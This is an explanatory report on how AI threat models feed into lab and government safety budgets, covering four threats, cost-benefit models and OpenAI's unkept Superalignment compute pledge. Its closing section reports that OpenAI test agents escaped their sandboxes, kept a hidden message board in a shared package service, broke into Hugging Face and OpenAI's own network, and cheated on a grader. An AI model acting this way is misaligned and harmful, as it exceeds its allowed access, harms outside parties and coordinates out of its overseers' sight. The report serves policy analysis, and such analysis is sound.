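# How AI threat models shape the budgets of AI labs and governments

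## Threat models, budgets and the steps between them

A threat model describes who or what could cause harm with AI, by which steps, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The idea comes from computer security and national security, where analysts work out who might attack a system before they decide how to protect it. AI labs (companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models), governments and independent researchers have all published threat models for advanced AI. The labs and governments also pay for tests of AI models, for security, and for red teams, which are people or systems that attack a model or an organisation to find its weaknesses. Their budgets depend on laws, customers and the previous year's figures as well as on threat models, and publishing an alarming scenario doesn't commit anyone to spending money on it.

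The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI labs, links threat models to resources in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). It says a company should start from the worst outcomes it can identify, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, and work out who would carry out the attack, with what skills and tools, and through which stages. The Forum argues that once a lab knows which stages stop most attackers, it can direct its safety resources towards keeping its model from helping with those stages. It also says the lab should write down its assumptions and revise the whole threat model as attackers change their methods.

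Many AI labs have a safety framework, a published policy that links levels of ability in a model to safeguards. These frameworks do not cover every harm from AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) lists the features that make a risk suitable for a framework. The model has to add danger beyond what existing tools allow, and there has to be a credible path to a harm that could be severe and widespread, and that could be sudden or irreversible. Four threats come up often in discussions of harm on this scale, although the labs' frameworks do not treat all four alike.

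### Four threats

Biological uplift is the threat that AI helps people make biological weapons. "Uplift" means how much more an attacker can do with an AI system than with other tools, such as a search engine. In October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that AI could "change the stakes" on bioweapons, according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026). The experimental evidence is less settled. In a 2025 laboratory trial, language models failed to give novices an advantage. Many people attribute such failures to tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only from working at the bench. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts and found another cause, which was that the models had often given wrong advice. Models' advice has since become more accurate,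 so the 2025 result is poor evidence about what a novice could do with a model from late 2026.

The cyber attack threat is that AI could help people break into computer systems, or break in by itself. The Frontier Model Forum reports that most labs watch for AI that can help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and for AI that can run an entire attack without a human. This threat has the most direct evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit and a panel of outside experts grade the labs, reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser. Mythos also wrote working attacks for them, in some cases for under $50 a run. Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair the flaws first, so it is hard to say how much of any cyber budget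 is a response to danger and how much is ordinary product development.

Loss of control is the threat that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and that nobody can reliably stop or correct them. It needs no human attacker. *Our Research Agenda*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists it among the government's research priorities as the risk of systems "taking harmful action without meaningful human oversight". The institute's staff break the threat down into abilities they can test. One set of 50 tasks covers the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. Experts disagree widely about how likely a loss-of-control catastrophe is. None has happened, so its frequency can't be estimated from past cases.

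Concentration of power is the threat that AI lets a company, a state or a small group gain power that others can no longer check. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways this could happen: leaders might command an AI workforce loyal only to them, someone might build hidden loyalties into AI systems, or a few people might get sole access to the most powerful systems. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by the pseudonymous author nonplus, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. The author says the figure rests on gut estimates, some of them passed through a simple model. More than half of the risk involves a head of government, while about 8% involves routes through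 the leader of an AI company. If that is roughly right, public money to counter this threat would usually come from governments whose own leaders are among its main potential sources.

### Eight steps from a scenario to an invoice

Getting from a frightening scenario to a payment takes eight steps. The example here is an imaginary lab whose new model is good at writing code, and all the figures are invented.

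1. Scenario. The lab's security staff describe how a criminal gang with little technical skill could use the model to break into hospital networks and hold patient records to ransom.
2. Estimate of risk. They guess that 60 such gangs make an attempt each year, that one in twenty succeeds without AI, and that each success does $10 million of damage. That makes three successes and $30 million. With the model's help they expect one gang in five to succeed, which makes twelve successes and $120 million. The model therefore adds $90 million of expected damage a year.
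3. Capability threshold. This is the level of ability in a model at which a lab or government says stronger safeguards are needed. The lab sets it at the point where the model doubles the share of novices who can break into an up-to-date office network.
4. Test, or evaluation. Sixty volunteers attack a practice network, thirty with the model and thirty with only a search engine. Twelve of those with the model get in, against three of the others. The model is over the threshold.
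5. Required safeguard, meaning a measure that prevents or limits the harm. The lab's policy calls for a filter on requests for help with break-ins, staff to review whatever the filter flags, and an outside red team to try to get past it.
6. Costing. The filter needs $3.0 million of computing a year, twelve reviewers cost $1.8 million and the red team costs $0.4 million, which comes to $5.2 million.
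7. Budget line. The finance department agrees to six reviewers instead of twelve and approves $4.3 million.
8. Money spent. The red team does its work and sends an invoice for $400,000, which the lab pays. Two of the six reviewer posts stay empty all year, so the accounts close at $4.0 million.

The safeguard's $5.2 million price depends on chips and salaries, and it would have been the same if the expected damage had been ten times the $90 million estimate. Whether spending should rise with the expected damage is a question for economic models. The chain can also run backwards, when a department that already has money looks for a scenario to justify it.

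In real labs, the middle of the chain is much better documented than either end. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies that had published safety policies by December 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These policies commonly include capability thresholds and tests, but estimates of risk tend to be less developed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes current practice as concentrated on thresholds, tests and safeguards, and so sets out a six-step procedure for turning test results into estimates of risk. It demonstrates the procedure on AI-assisted cyber attacks.

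Capability thresholds are a compromise between measuring risk and measuring computing power. A lab could in principle set its threshold directly in terms of risk, such as expected damage per year, but the Frontier Model Forum considers future risks too uncertain for that to work reliably. The amount of computing used in training is far easier to measure but is a poor guide to danger. Capability thresholds still require a good deal of judgment, since many depend on whether a model gives "significant" or "meaningful" uplift, and the labs have not agreed on what those words mean. Two labs could therefore look at the same test result and only one of them conclude that it had to buy anything.

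Some changes to safeguards can be traced to a specific test. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, got early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with its outer filters switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them, and it released the model on 17 November. The variants with full production safeguards had already refused such requests, so the change strengthened a second layer of defence. A testing report of this kind does not establish what the change cost or which budget covered it.

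The published reasoning tends to stop before anyone estimates costs. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyber attack and loss of control. For each, it works from catastrophic outcomes to threat scenarios, and then to thresholds, tests and safeguards. Meta also promises that its director of alignment and risk will have "sufficient" people, money and computing power to assess and reduce risks as well as the state of the art allows. This gives a named office a claim on the company's resources, but Meta gives no amount that an outsider could check against its accounts.

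### What an outsider can count

Four kinds of resource leave traces: cash, staff, compute and model credits. They do not convert neatly into one another.

Cash is the easiest resource to compare, and it appears in grants, contracts and public accounts. Staff numbers are often easier to find than salaries, but job titles are misleading because an engineer on a "safety" team may spend most of the week making the product more reliable. Compute is time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. It can be a lab's scarcest resource, so how a lab divides its compute may reveal more about its priorities than how it divides its payroll. But compute is hard to attribute to one purpose, since a single training run can make a model both safer and easier to sell. Model credits are free or prepaid use of a company's models, given in place of cash. A lab that gives away $1 million of credits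 at list price spends less than that if the model is cheap to run, and perhaps nothing if the recipient never uses them. Adding credits at list price to cash grants therefore overstates what the lab has given up.

A lab's "safety share" is the part of its compute, staff, papers or money that goes to safety work. The number means little until someone states what counts as safety work and what total it is a share of.

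Public money passes through several stages before it is spent. In the United States, the president sends Congress a request. Congress may pass an authorization, a law that permits a programme and often caps its funding but provides no money. An appropriation is the law that provides the money. The agency then signs contracts, hires people and pays the bills, sometimes years later. A programme could have a request of $100 million, an authorization of $80 million, an appropriation of $30 million and spending of $22 million by the end of the year, so four news reports could give different figures and all be correct. British officials call the amount actually spent the outturn.

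A pledge or an announcement is weaker evidence than a record of actual spending because it is easy to make and its maker can drop it later. Conditions change, posts stay vacant, and a sum announced as "up to $50 million" turns out to include money from an older programme. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger lines. It also judged stated commitments at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI to be an unreliable guide to practice. These findings mostly concern conduct, so they are only indirect evidence about spending pledges, but a company under competitive pressure has similar reasons to weaken or drop either kind.

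Government announcements need the same care. *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) reported that McCallum also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre in the October speech. Launching a centre is good evidence that officials take a threat seriously, but only later financial accounts could establish whether its staff are new or moved from other teams. Accounts can prove that money was spent without explaining why, while announcements usually include reasons, so a claim that a threat model influenced a budget needs both.

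### When a threat model has shaped a budget

A threat model shaped a budget if the budget came after it, cites it, divides the money in a way that matches it, and would probably not have included the spending without it.

The simplest condition to check is that the threat model came before the spending decision. A contract that predates the threat model counts against influence, and so does an old programme under a new name. The relevant date for the threat model is when the people who control the money first had the analysis. Its publication date can mislead, because a lab may act on an internal draft months before it is published.

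Citation means that the budget document, contract or law lists the threat, or an analysis of it, as a reason for the spending. If the documents that released the money mention only economic growth or national competitiveness, and the threat appears only in the press release, that is evidence against the threat model having shaped the spending. A citation is easy to add after the decision, so it is the strongest evidence when it is specific, for example when a contract pays for a test of the ability that the threat model identified.

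The third condition concerns how the funder divides the money. If an organisation ranks biological weapons as its gravest concern and then gives every team the same 5% rise, the ranking did not shape the division. But a grave threat may get little money for a good reason, such as having a cheap remedy. The AI Security Institute chooses its work partly by severity and partly by whether a government-backed research body is best placed to do it, so it could spend little on a serious threat that others are better placed to address. The evidence that a threat model did not influence a budget is strongest when the division of money departs from the model and nobody offers such a reason.

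The last condition is the hardest to test because it concerns what would have happened without the threat model. It fails if something else would have produced the same spending, such as a legal duty, customer demand or a recent scandal, or if the money went on a security upgrade that any large company would have bought. Similar spending by organisations that never adopted the threat model would also suggest that the condition fails. Legal duties are a plausible alternative cause, since the Future of Life Institute observed labs publishing fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Even then, the threat model may have influenced the legislators who wrote those duties. The best evidence that the condition holds is a budget that changed when the threat assessment changed and other pressures did not, or a decision-maker's record from the time stating what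 the organisation would otherwise have done.

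## How much spending the threats would justify, and how budgets are usually set

Whether a budget is too small for a threat depends on how much reducing the threat is worth. For dangers to life, governments often use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount a population would pay to prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that US agencies estimate this value mainly from the extra wages people earn in risky jobs. The agencies' estimates are usually $10 million or a little more.

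A company protecting its own assets can more simply compare the price of security with the loss it expects to avoid. Either way, the calculation depends on the probability of the harm and how much spending reduces it.

### What a state would pay

If AI gave each of 340 million Americans a 0.1% chance of dying in a catastrophe each year, expected deaths would be 340,000 a year. A government programme that cut this risk by a tenth would prevent 34,000 of them, which is worth $340 billion a year at $10 million a life. If the risk were a hundred times smaller, the same programme would prevent 340 expected deaths a year and be worth $3.4 billion a year.

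Both figures are the most a government should pay for the reduction in risk. If the reduction costs only $50 million, the government should pay only that. If it costs $5 billion, the government should pay at the higher risk but not at the lower one. Even $3.4 billion is about eleven times what the United States devoted to asteroid defence in 2025, which *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) puts at roughly $300 million.

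Shulman and Thornley apply the method to a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They estimate that the package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and judge that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points over that decade. A 0.1-point reduction would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. When they use cautious values throughout, with $7 million per life and a 7% annual discount for the delay, the benefit is still $646 billion. With less cautious values, including a 0.5-point reduction in risk, the benefit is more than twenty times the cost.

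At most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion package that Shulman and Thornley itemise is for AI safety and governance. The largest item is a Biden administration request of $88.2 billion over five years for biological threats, which they extend to ten years. The biological measures also have a justification that doesn't depend on forecasting anything unprecedented. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 happen about once a century, and Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year.

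The AI measures have no such record, and the package could pass the test even if they achieved nothing. But they wouldn't have to achieve much to justify their cost. On the same cautious values, spending $10 billion is justified if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by 1 in 65,000, or about 0.0015 percentage points.

### Jones's model of the best amount

Shulman and Thornley ask whether a given package is worth its price. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what amount would be best. In his model one person stands for the whole population and divides income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which either strikes at the end of a period of about ten years or never does. AI development goes ahead regardless. The person should keep spending until the last dollar does as much good by lowering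 the risk as it would have done as consumption. Jones rearranges that condition into

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where s is the share of GDP that goes to reducing the risk. On the right, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk itself, and V is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. Jones suggests 0.01 for η and 1% for δ. For V he divides $10 million by average US consumption of $56,000 and gets about 180. Multiplying the three gives 0.018, or roughly 1.8% of GDP.

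The full version of the model needs more assumptions about how much spending reduces the risk. In the baseline, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The baseline gives no weight to the welfare of future generations. Jones finds that the best share to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Since nobody knows the right inputs, he also runs the model 10 million times with different ones. The best share averages 8.1% across these runs, but it is zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it.

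The baseline result fails a simple cost-benefit check, though. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years uses up about 1.6 years of output, or $134,000 per American at the $85,000 of GDP per person that Jones uses. In return, each person's risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The discrepancy seems to come from the time units in the March 2025 draft, which counts ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk but values lives in single years of consumption. If the cost also covers all ten years, the first dollar buys less than 50 cents of benefit, so the best share of GDP to spend in the baseline is zero.

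The same correction shrinks the 1.8% from the short formula to 0.18%, which for the United States is still about $50 billion a year. The formula and the full model now give different results because they use different assumptions about how much the first dollars reduce the risk. The first dollars reduce it a great deal in the formula, where η is fixed at 0.01, but only a little in the full model, where each later dollar reduces it slightly less.

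Jones's opening argument is unaffected. A population that values lives at $10 million each should pay up to $100,000 per person to avoid a 1% risk of death. Spread over ten to twenty years, that is 5–10% of income a year. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses a different method and reaches a similar figure, finding that society should give up at least 10% of its consumption every year if the risk is about 1%. But both figures are for removing the risk entirely, which nobody knows how to do.

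### What a firm would pay

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) presents the best-known model of a company's security budget. In the model, a firm has information that an attacker might steal, corrupt or block. Its expected loss is the chance of a successful attack multiplied by the damage. Each additional dollar of security spending lowers that chance by less than the one before, and the firm should stop when another dollar would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar. Gordon and Loeb prove that this stopping point is always below 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss for two broad families of curves relating spending to the chance of a breach.

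A firm with a 5% chance of losing $10 billion has an expected loss of $500 million, so the Gordon–Loeb ceiling on its security spending is about $184 million. The best amount can be lower. If the first $125 million of security halves the chance of the loss and each further halving costs twice as much as the one before, which is one of the curves Gordon and Loeb allow, the firm should spend exactly $125 million. That spending cuts its expected loss by $250 million, while the next halving would cost another $250 million and cut the expected loss by only $125 million.

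If nine-tenths of the damage falls on other people, the firm's own expected loss drops to $50 million and its ceiling to $18.4 million. On the curve above, the firm should then spend nothing, because the first dollar saves it only 40 cents, although it saves society four dollars. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) describes an extension of the model that also counts outsiders' losses, which brings the ceiling back to $184 million. The firm has no financial reason to use that version unless courts, regulators or customers make it pay for the damage. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) calls the result "rational underinvestment".

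An AI lab loses an asset if a thief copies its model, but if someone uses the model to attack a hospital or make a pathogen, nearly all the harm falls on people who never dealt with the lab. A lab that considered only its own losses would therefore pay to protect its models and its customers' data long before it paid for filters against biological misuse, even if biological misuse were a far greater danger.

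The 37% limit holds only if the firm already has some security in place, so that new measures bring no large fixed costs. It also depends on the curve that relates spending to risk. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed a curve that satisfies all of Gordon and Loeb's general assumptions and justifies spending close to 50% of the expected loss. After relaxing one technical assumption, he got close to 100%. In his examples, a limited sum removes almost the whole threat and returns fall slowly until then, so spending nearly that whole sum is justified. For the firm above, the ceiling would rise to close to $250 million in the first case and $500 million in the second. Mathematicians have since extended the 37% limit to many other curves, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, but it does not hold for every curve.

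Gordon and Loeb also assume that a firm cares only about average outcomes. They consider this assumption unrealistic for catastrophic losses, which they exclude along with the protection of national assets. A lab could therefore use their model to decide how much to spend protecting its customer database, but the model doesn't apply to spending against a pandemic.

### Two numbers nobody has

The probability of an AI catastrophe is disputed, and the results of the worked examples above rise and fall with it. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, points out that question framing can bias such answers, and quotes critics who think the survey looked at AI from the standpoint of people already worried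 about extinction. Shulman and Thornley concede that in an earlier survey, researchers' answers changed implausibly with small changes in wording.

However, uncertainty about the odds is a poor reason for a small budget. Lashkari raises the possibility that a government might dislike not knowing the odds, as well as the danger itself. Such a government could plan for the worst odds it considers plausible, and might then spend more than one that used the average. He also asks about catastrophes in which nobody dies, such as a concentration of economic and political power. A value per life saved doesn't measure the harm from those, so these models are less informative about concentration of power than about the other three threats in the first section.

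How much risk a further dollar removes is even harder to estimate. Jones assumes, as a round number, that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk, and in his simulations he lets that share range from nothing to 99%. Shulman and Thornley's figure of 0.1 points is also a judgment. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people trying to reduce AI risk often accuse one another of increasing it. The models of Jones and of Gordon and Loeb can't represent this possibility because both assume that spending never increases risk.

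The same gap appears when a lab shifts compute to safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that moves compute from its customers to safety research while AI advances from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything. The extra research cuts the chance of losing control of AI during that period from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the starting risk assumed. Customers lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received over the period. The trade looks good if one accepts the starting risks and the assumed effect of research on them, but both are judgments. A companion work, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), states that nobody has measured how much danger safety research removes.

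### Paying to find out

One reply is that a government or lab can buy information about a threat before it buys protection. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. If it is real, the safeguard prevents $6 billion of expected damage. If not, it prevents nothing. On average the safeguard prevents $600 million of damage, which is less than it costs, so a government that has to decide now should refuse it.

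A perfect test would reveal a real danger one time in ten, and the government would then buy the safeguard and come out $5 billion ahead. The test is therefore worth $500 million on average. A more realistic test might catch 80% of real dangers and raise a false alarm in 10% of harmless cases. The government would then have an 8% chance of gaining $5 billion and a 9% chance of wasting $1 billion, so the test would be worth $310 million. If it cost $20 million, it would be a bargain, even though the safeguard looked too expensive without a test.

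This argument can justify spending on evaluations even for someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely, but only if at least one possible result would change what somebody does. If a lab would release its model with the same safeguards whatever the test found, the test is worth nothing for that decision.

The test also has to measure how much a safeguard reduces the danger. Most capability tests only help estimate how large the danger is. The imaginary lab in the first section would have to repeat its volunteer trial with the filter switched on to learn how much protection its $5.2 million bought. Gan's companion model illustrates how much this knowledge could be worth. Under one plan, a lab that must keep catastrophe risk below a ceiling, and has to allow for safety research being weak, gives up 13% of the value of its services over five years. If the lab knew that the research was as productive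 as Gan's central estimate, it could choose a cheaper plan and give up 4.1%.

### How budgets are usually set

Asteroid defence is a useful comparison because the danger is easier to calculate than AI's and the remedy is better understood. Chevalier estimates that about $3 billion of US spending removed a 0.0012% chance, over ten years, of an asteroid wiping out the American population. This implies that the government valued each life at around $0.75 million, a tenth of the benchmark she takes from Jones. Yet only 9% of adults in a 2023 poll thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence. Congress had told the agency in 2005 to find and track large asteroids, but at first provided very little money to do it. Chevalier suggests that voters find very small probabilities hard to judge, and that countries are tempted to let others pay for protection that covers everyone. If she is right, AI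 spending will also fall short of the amount the models justify, and other factors will determine its size.

*The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964), by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, gives the classic account of how budgets are usually set. Officials cannot compare every programme with every other from scratch each year, so they treat most of last year's budget as settled and argue about small additions and cuts. Agencies ask for somewhat more than they expect, reviewers trim the request, and each programme defends what it regards as its fair share. Under this theory, called incrementalism, the best predictor of an AI programme's budget is its previous budget. A body such as Britain's AI Security Institute would get a little more or a little less each year, whatever its tests found. Money for new threats would mostly be added to existing programmes, and the split between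 biological, cyber and other work would hardly change when assessments of those threats did.

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones accepted much of this but thought it left out the most important years. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they argued that a small circle of officials, legislators and interest groups usually controls a policy and keeps it stable. Then people start to see the issue differently, or a new committee or agency takes it up, and growing attention attracts more attention until the policy changes abruptly. They later found the same pattern in US budget data, which had more tiny and enormous annual changes than a bell curve would predict, and fewer moderate ones.

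For AI spending, their theory predicts several flat years despite mounting warnings, then a jump by a factor of two or five. The jump should come with a change in who handles AI or how they describe it, for example when a research question becomes a matter of national security. Spending can also drop suddenly in the same way. A budget that rose by 15% each year in line with a steadily rising estimate of risk would be evidence against the theory.

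Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) looks at one common trigger for such changes, the focusing event. He uses the term for a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 is a standard example. Congress had argued about oil-spill legislation for years and passed it in 1990. Focusing events matter most when an organised group already has a proposal and can use the event to press for it.

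If Birkland is right, spending on AI threats will follow incidents more closely than reports, and will go to the kind of harm that made the news. This favors spending on cyber attacks, which happen often and leave identifiable victims. A biological attack would have an enormous effect on budgets, but only after it happened. Concentration of power would get the least money, because it could advance through a long series of contracts, appointments and legal changes, none of which would look like a disaster on its own.

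These three accounts describe governments, but a lab's total spending can double within a year. For labs, the incremental prediction is better stated as safety keeping a stable share of total spending. Focusing events should also matter to labs, especially a theft, a lawsuit or a public failure that drives customers away.

A rise in spending after an incident can be hard to interpret, because officials may be responding to the publicity or to what the incident showed about the risk. A careful official who learns that AI agents can break into hospitals should raise the estimate of that risk and the budget with it. Where the money goes and how long it lasts should help distinguish the two motives. An official responding to evidence would also fund work on related dangers that the incident revealed, and would keep funding it after the news coverage ended unless new tests gave a reason to cut.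 One responding to publicity would focus on preventing a repeat of the same incident, then neglect the budget once attention moved elsewhere.

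## OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute for controlling superhuman AI

If budgets follow incidents more closely than reports, a threat model published before any serious incident should have little effect on spending. One test is OpenAI's Superalignment team, announced in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised this work a fifth of the compute the company had secured by then. It was responding to a hypothetical scenario, because no AI system had yet escaped its operators' control in a serious way.

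Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could arrive within the decade and lead to human extinction. Developers relied on people to judge their models' behaviour, and Sutskever and Leike expected this to fail once the models were much smarter than the people judging them. They planned to build an automated researcher roughly as good as a human one, then run it on vast amounts of compute to solve the problem for more powerful systems.

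Compute was therefore what the plan needed most. But in its announcement OpenAI went almost directly from a scenario to a budget, without giving a probability of catastrophe or a calculation of how much compute the research would take. The 20% looks more like a round number chosen to signal commitment than an estimate of what the research required. Leike wrote at the time that it was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

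### A share of a fixed amount

OpenAI's exact promise was "20% of the compute we've secured to date", over four years. The amount was based on what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so later purchases did not increase it. A lab that keeps buying chips can fulfil such a promise while the research gets a shrinking share of its compute.

OpenAI also never explained how it would spread the 20% over the four years, according to a person familiar with the team's work (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). It could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

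Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 and doubled its total every year. These figures are invented, and the example assumes all chips are equally fast. The table shows how many chips would be available for the research under each schedule, with their share of that year's total in brackets.

| Year from July 2023 | All chips | 20% each year | 5% each year | Mostly in year four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
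| 1 | 100,000 | 20,000 (20%) | 5,000 (5%) | 1,000 (1%) |
| 2 | 200,000 | 20,000 (10%) | 5,000 (2.5%) | 1,000 (0.5%) |
| 3 | 400,000 | 20,000 (5%) | 5,000 (1.3%) | 1,000 (0.3%) |
| 4 | 800,000 | 20,000 (2.5%) | 5,000 (0.6%) | 17,000 (2.1%) |

On the most generous schedule, the researchers keep 20,000 chips for all four years, but their share of the company's compute falls from 20% to 2.5%. Each of the other two schedules provides a quarter as much computing, or 1.3% of the company's total over the same period.

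OpenAI also expected many teams to contribute to the work, so it could have counted compute that other teams used. An outsider could not check the promise without knowing the schedule, the total compute that the fifth was based on, and which projects counted.

### What the team received

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that OpenAI never kept the promise. Superalignment's compute came out of the company's regular budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and the team's share never came close to 20%. Researchers could ask for extra compute between those reviews, but senior managers routinely turned the team down. The team still published some research, including experiments that used a weaker model to control a stronger one. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

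A *New Yorker* investigation later put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. If that is a share of the compute secured by July 2023, it is far too little for either of the first two schedules but would fit the third, under which most of the compute was not due until the year starting in July 2026. But OpenAI disbanded the team, the main intended recipient, in May 2024, more than two years earlier.

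Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike made a similar complaint under his own name when he resigned that month, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start.

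According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win compute for it. This resembles Wildavsky's account of budgeting, in which every programme must defend its share in each round. The team had lost its advocate, though by OpenAI's own account the threat was no less serious than before.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. TheBlaze reported that Altman replied publicly to Leike, "he's right we have a lot more to do". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then described an approach that emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical ways to make future models safe. That was a defensible research strategy, since researchers can settle some questions by testing real models that they can't settle by speculating about superintelligence. It also meant that OpenAI would discover some dangers only after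 building the models that posed them.

### Teams, thresholds and grants after 2024

OpenAI moved the team's roughly 25 remaining members to other jobs in the company. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of AGI, a single AI system as smart as any person, had left by August 2024. OpenAI later dissolved two smaller groups, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment in February 2026. Safety work can continue after a reorganisation, but it becomes harder to count. According to Tech Brew, Altman told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", a description that almost any budget could fit.

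OpenAI now linked threats to safeguards mainly through its Preparedness Framework. The first version, from December 2023, covered cyber attack, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the categories with capability thresholds to three: biological and chemical weapons, cyber attack, and AI that improves itself. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the removal of persuasion. Several dangers closer to the 2023 scenario, such as a model copying itself or undermining its safeguards, became research topics without thresholds.

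Each of the three categories has a High and a Critical threshold. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI promised to halt development until it had worked out what those safeguards should be. By 2026, a model's hacking ability could therefore stop its training, but there was no equivalent threshold for attempts to evade its operators.

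OpenAI and its parent also promised money to outsiders. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, pledged $25 billion, with no end date, for health research and "AI resilience", its term for helping society withstand harm from AI. In March 2026 the Foundation said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on several causes, including resilience. Neither figure shows how much would go to resilience. OpenAI's smaller commitment of $7.5 million for independent alignment research, announced in February 2026, is easier to link to the threat of losing control of AI. The grant was to be made through the Alignment Project, a fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute.

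### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, partly to decide what safeguards they would need before release. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. Some sandboxes could reach Artifactory, a shared service that supplied software packages.

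The trouble had started in May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). During the training of new research models, agents began leaving files for one another in Artifactory, using it as a message board. They also found a way through it to the internet. One of OpenAI's teams noticed both problems in late May, but the managers who responded when Artifactory failed in early July did not understand the significance of these problems. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted the tests.

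By 8 July the agents had a new message board. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face login credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. The agents then exploited previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software and took control of several groups of its servers. They also attacked OpenAI's own research network and gained full administrator access to part of it. OpenAI's security team detected them on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed an attack.

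METR investigated independently with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. In their August 2026 report, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

OpenAI put more emphasis on cheating, but its evidence supports the same conclusion. Of the tasks discussed on the message board, 93% came from a set of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved. Most of the agents had already obtained the answers by cheating. They kept going because they had read online that the grader would also check how they found each answer. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

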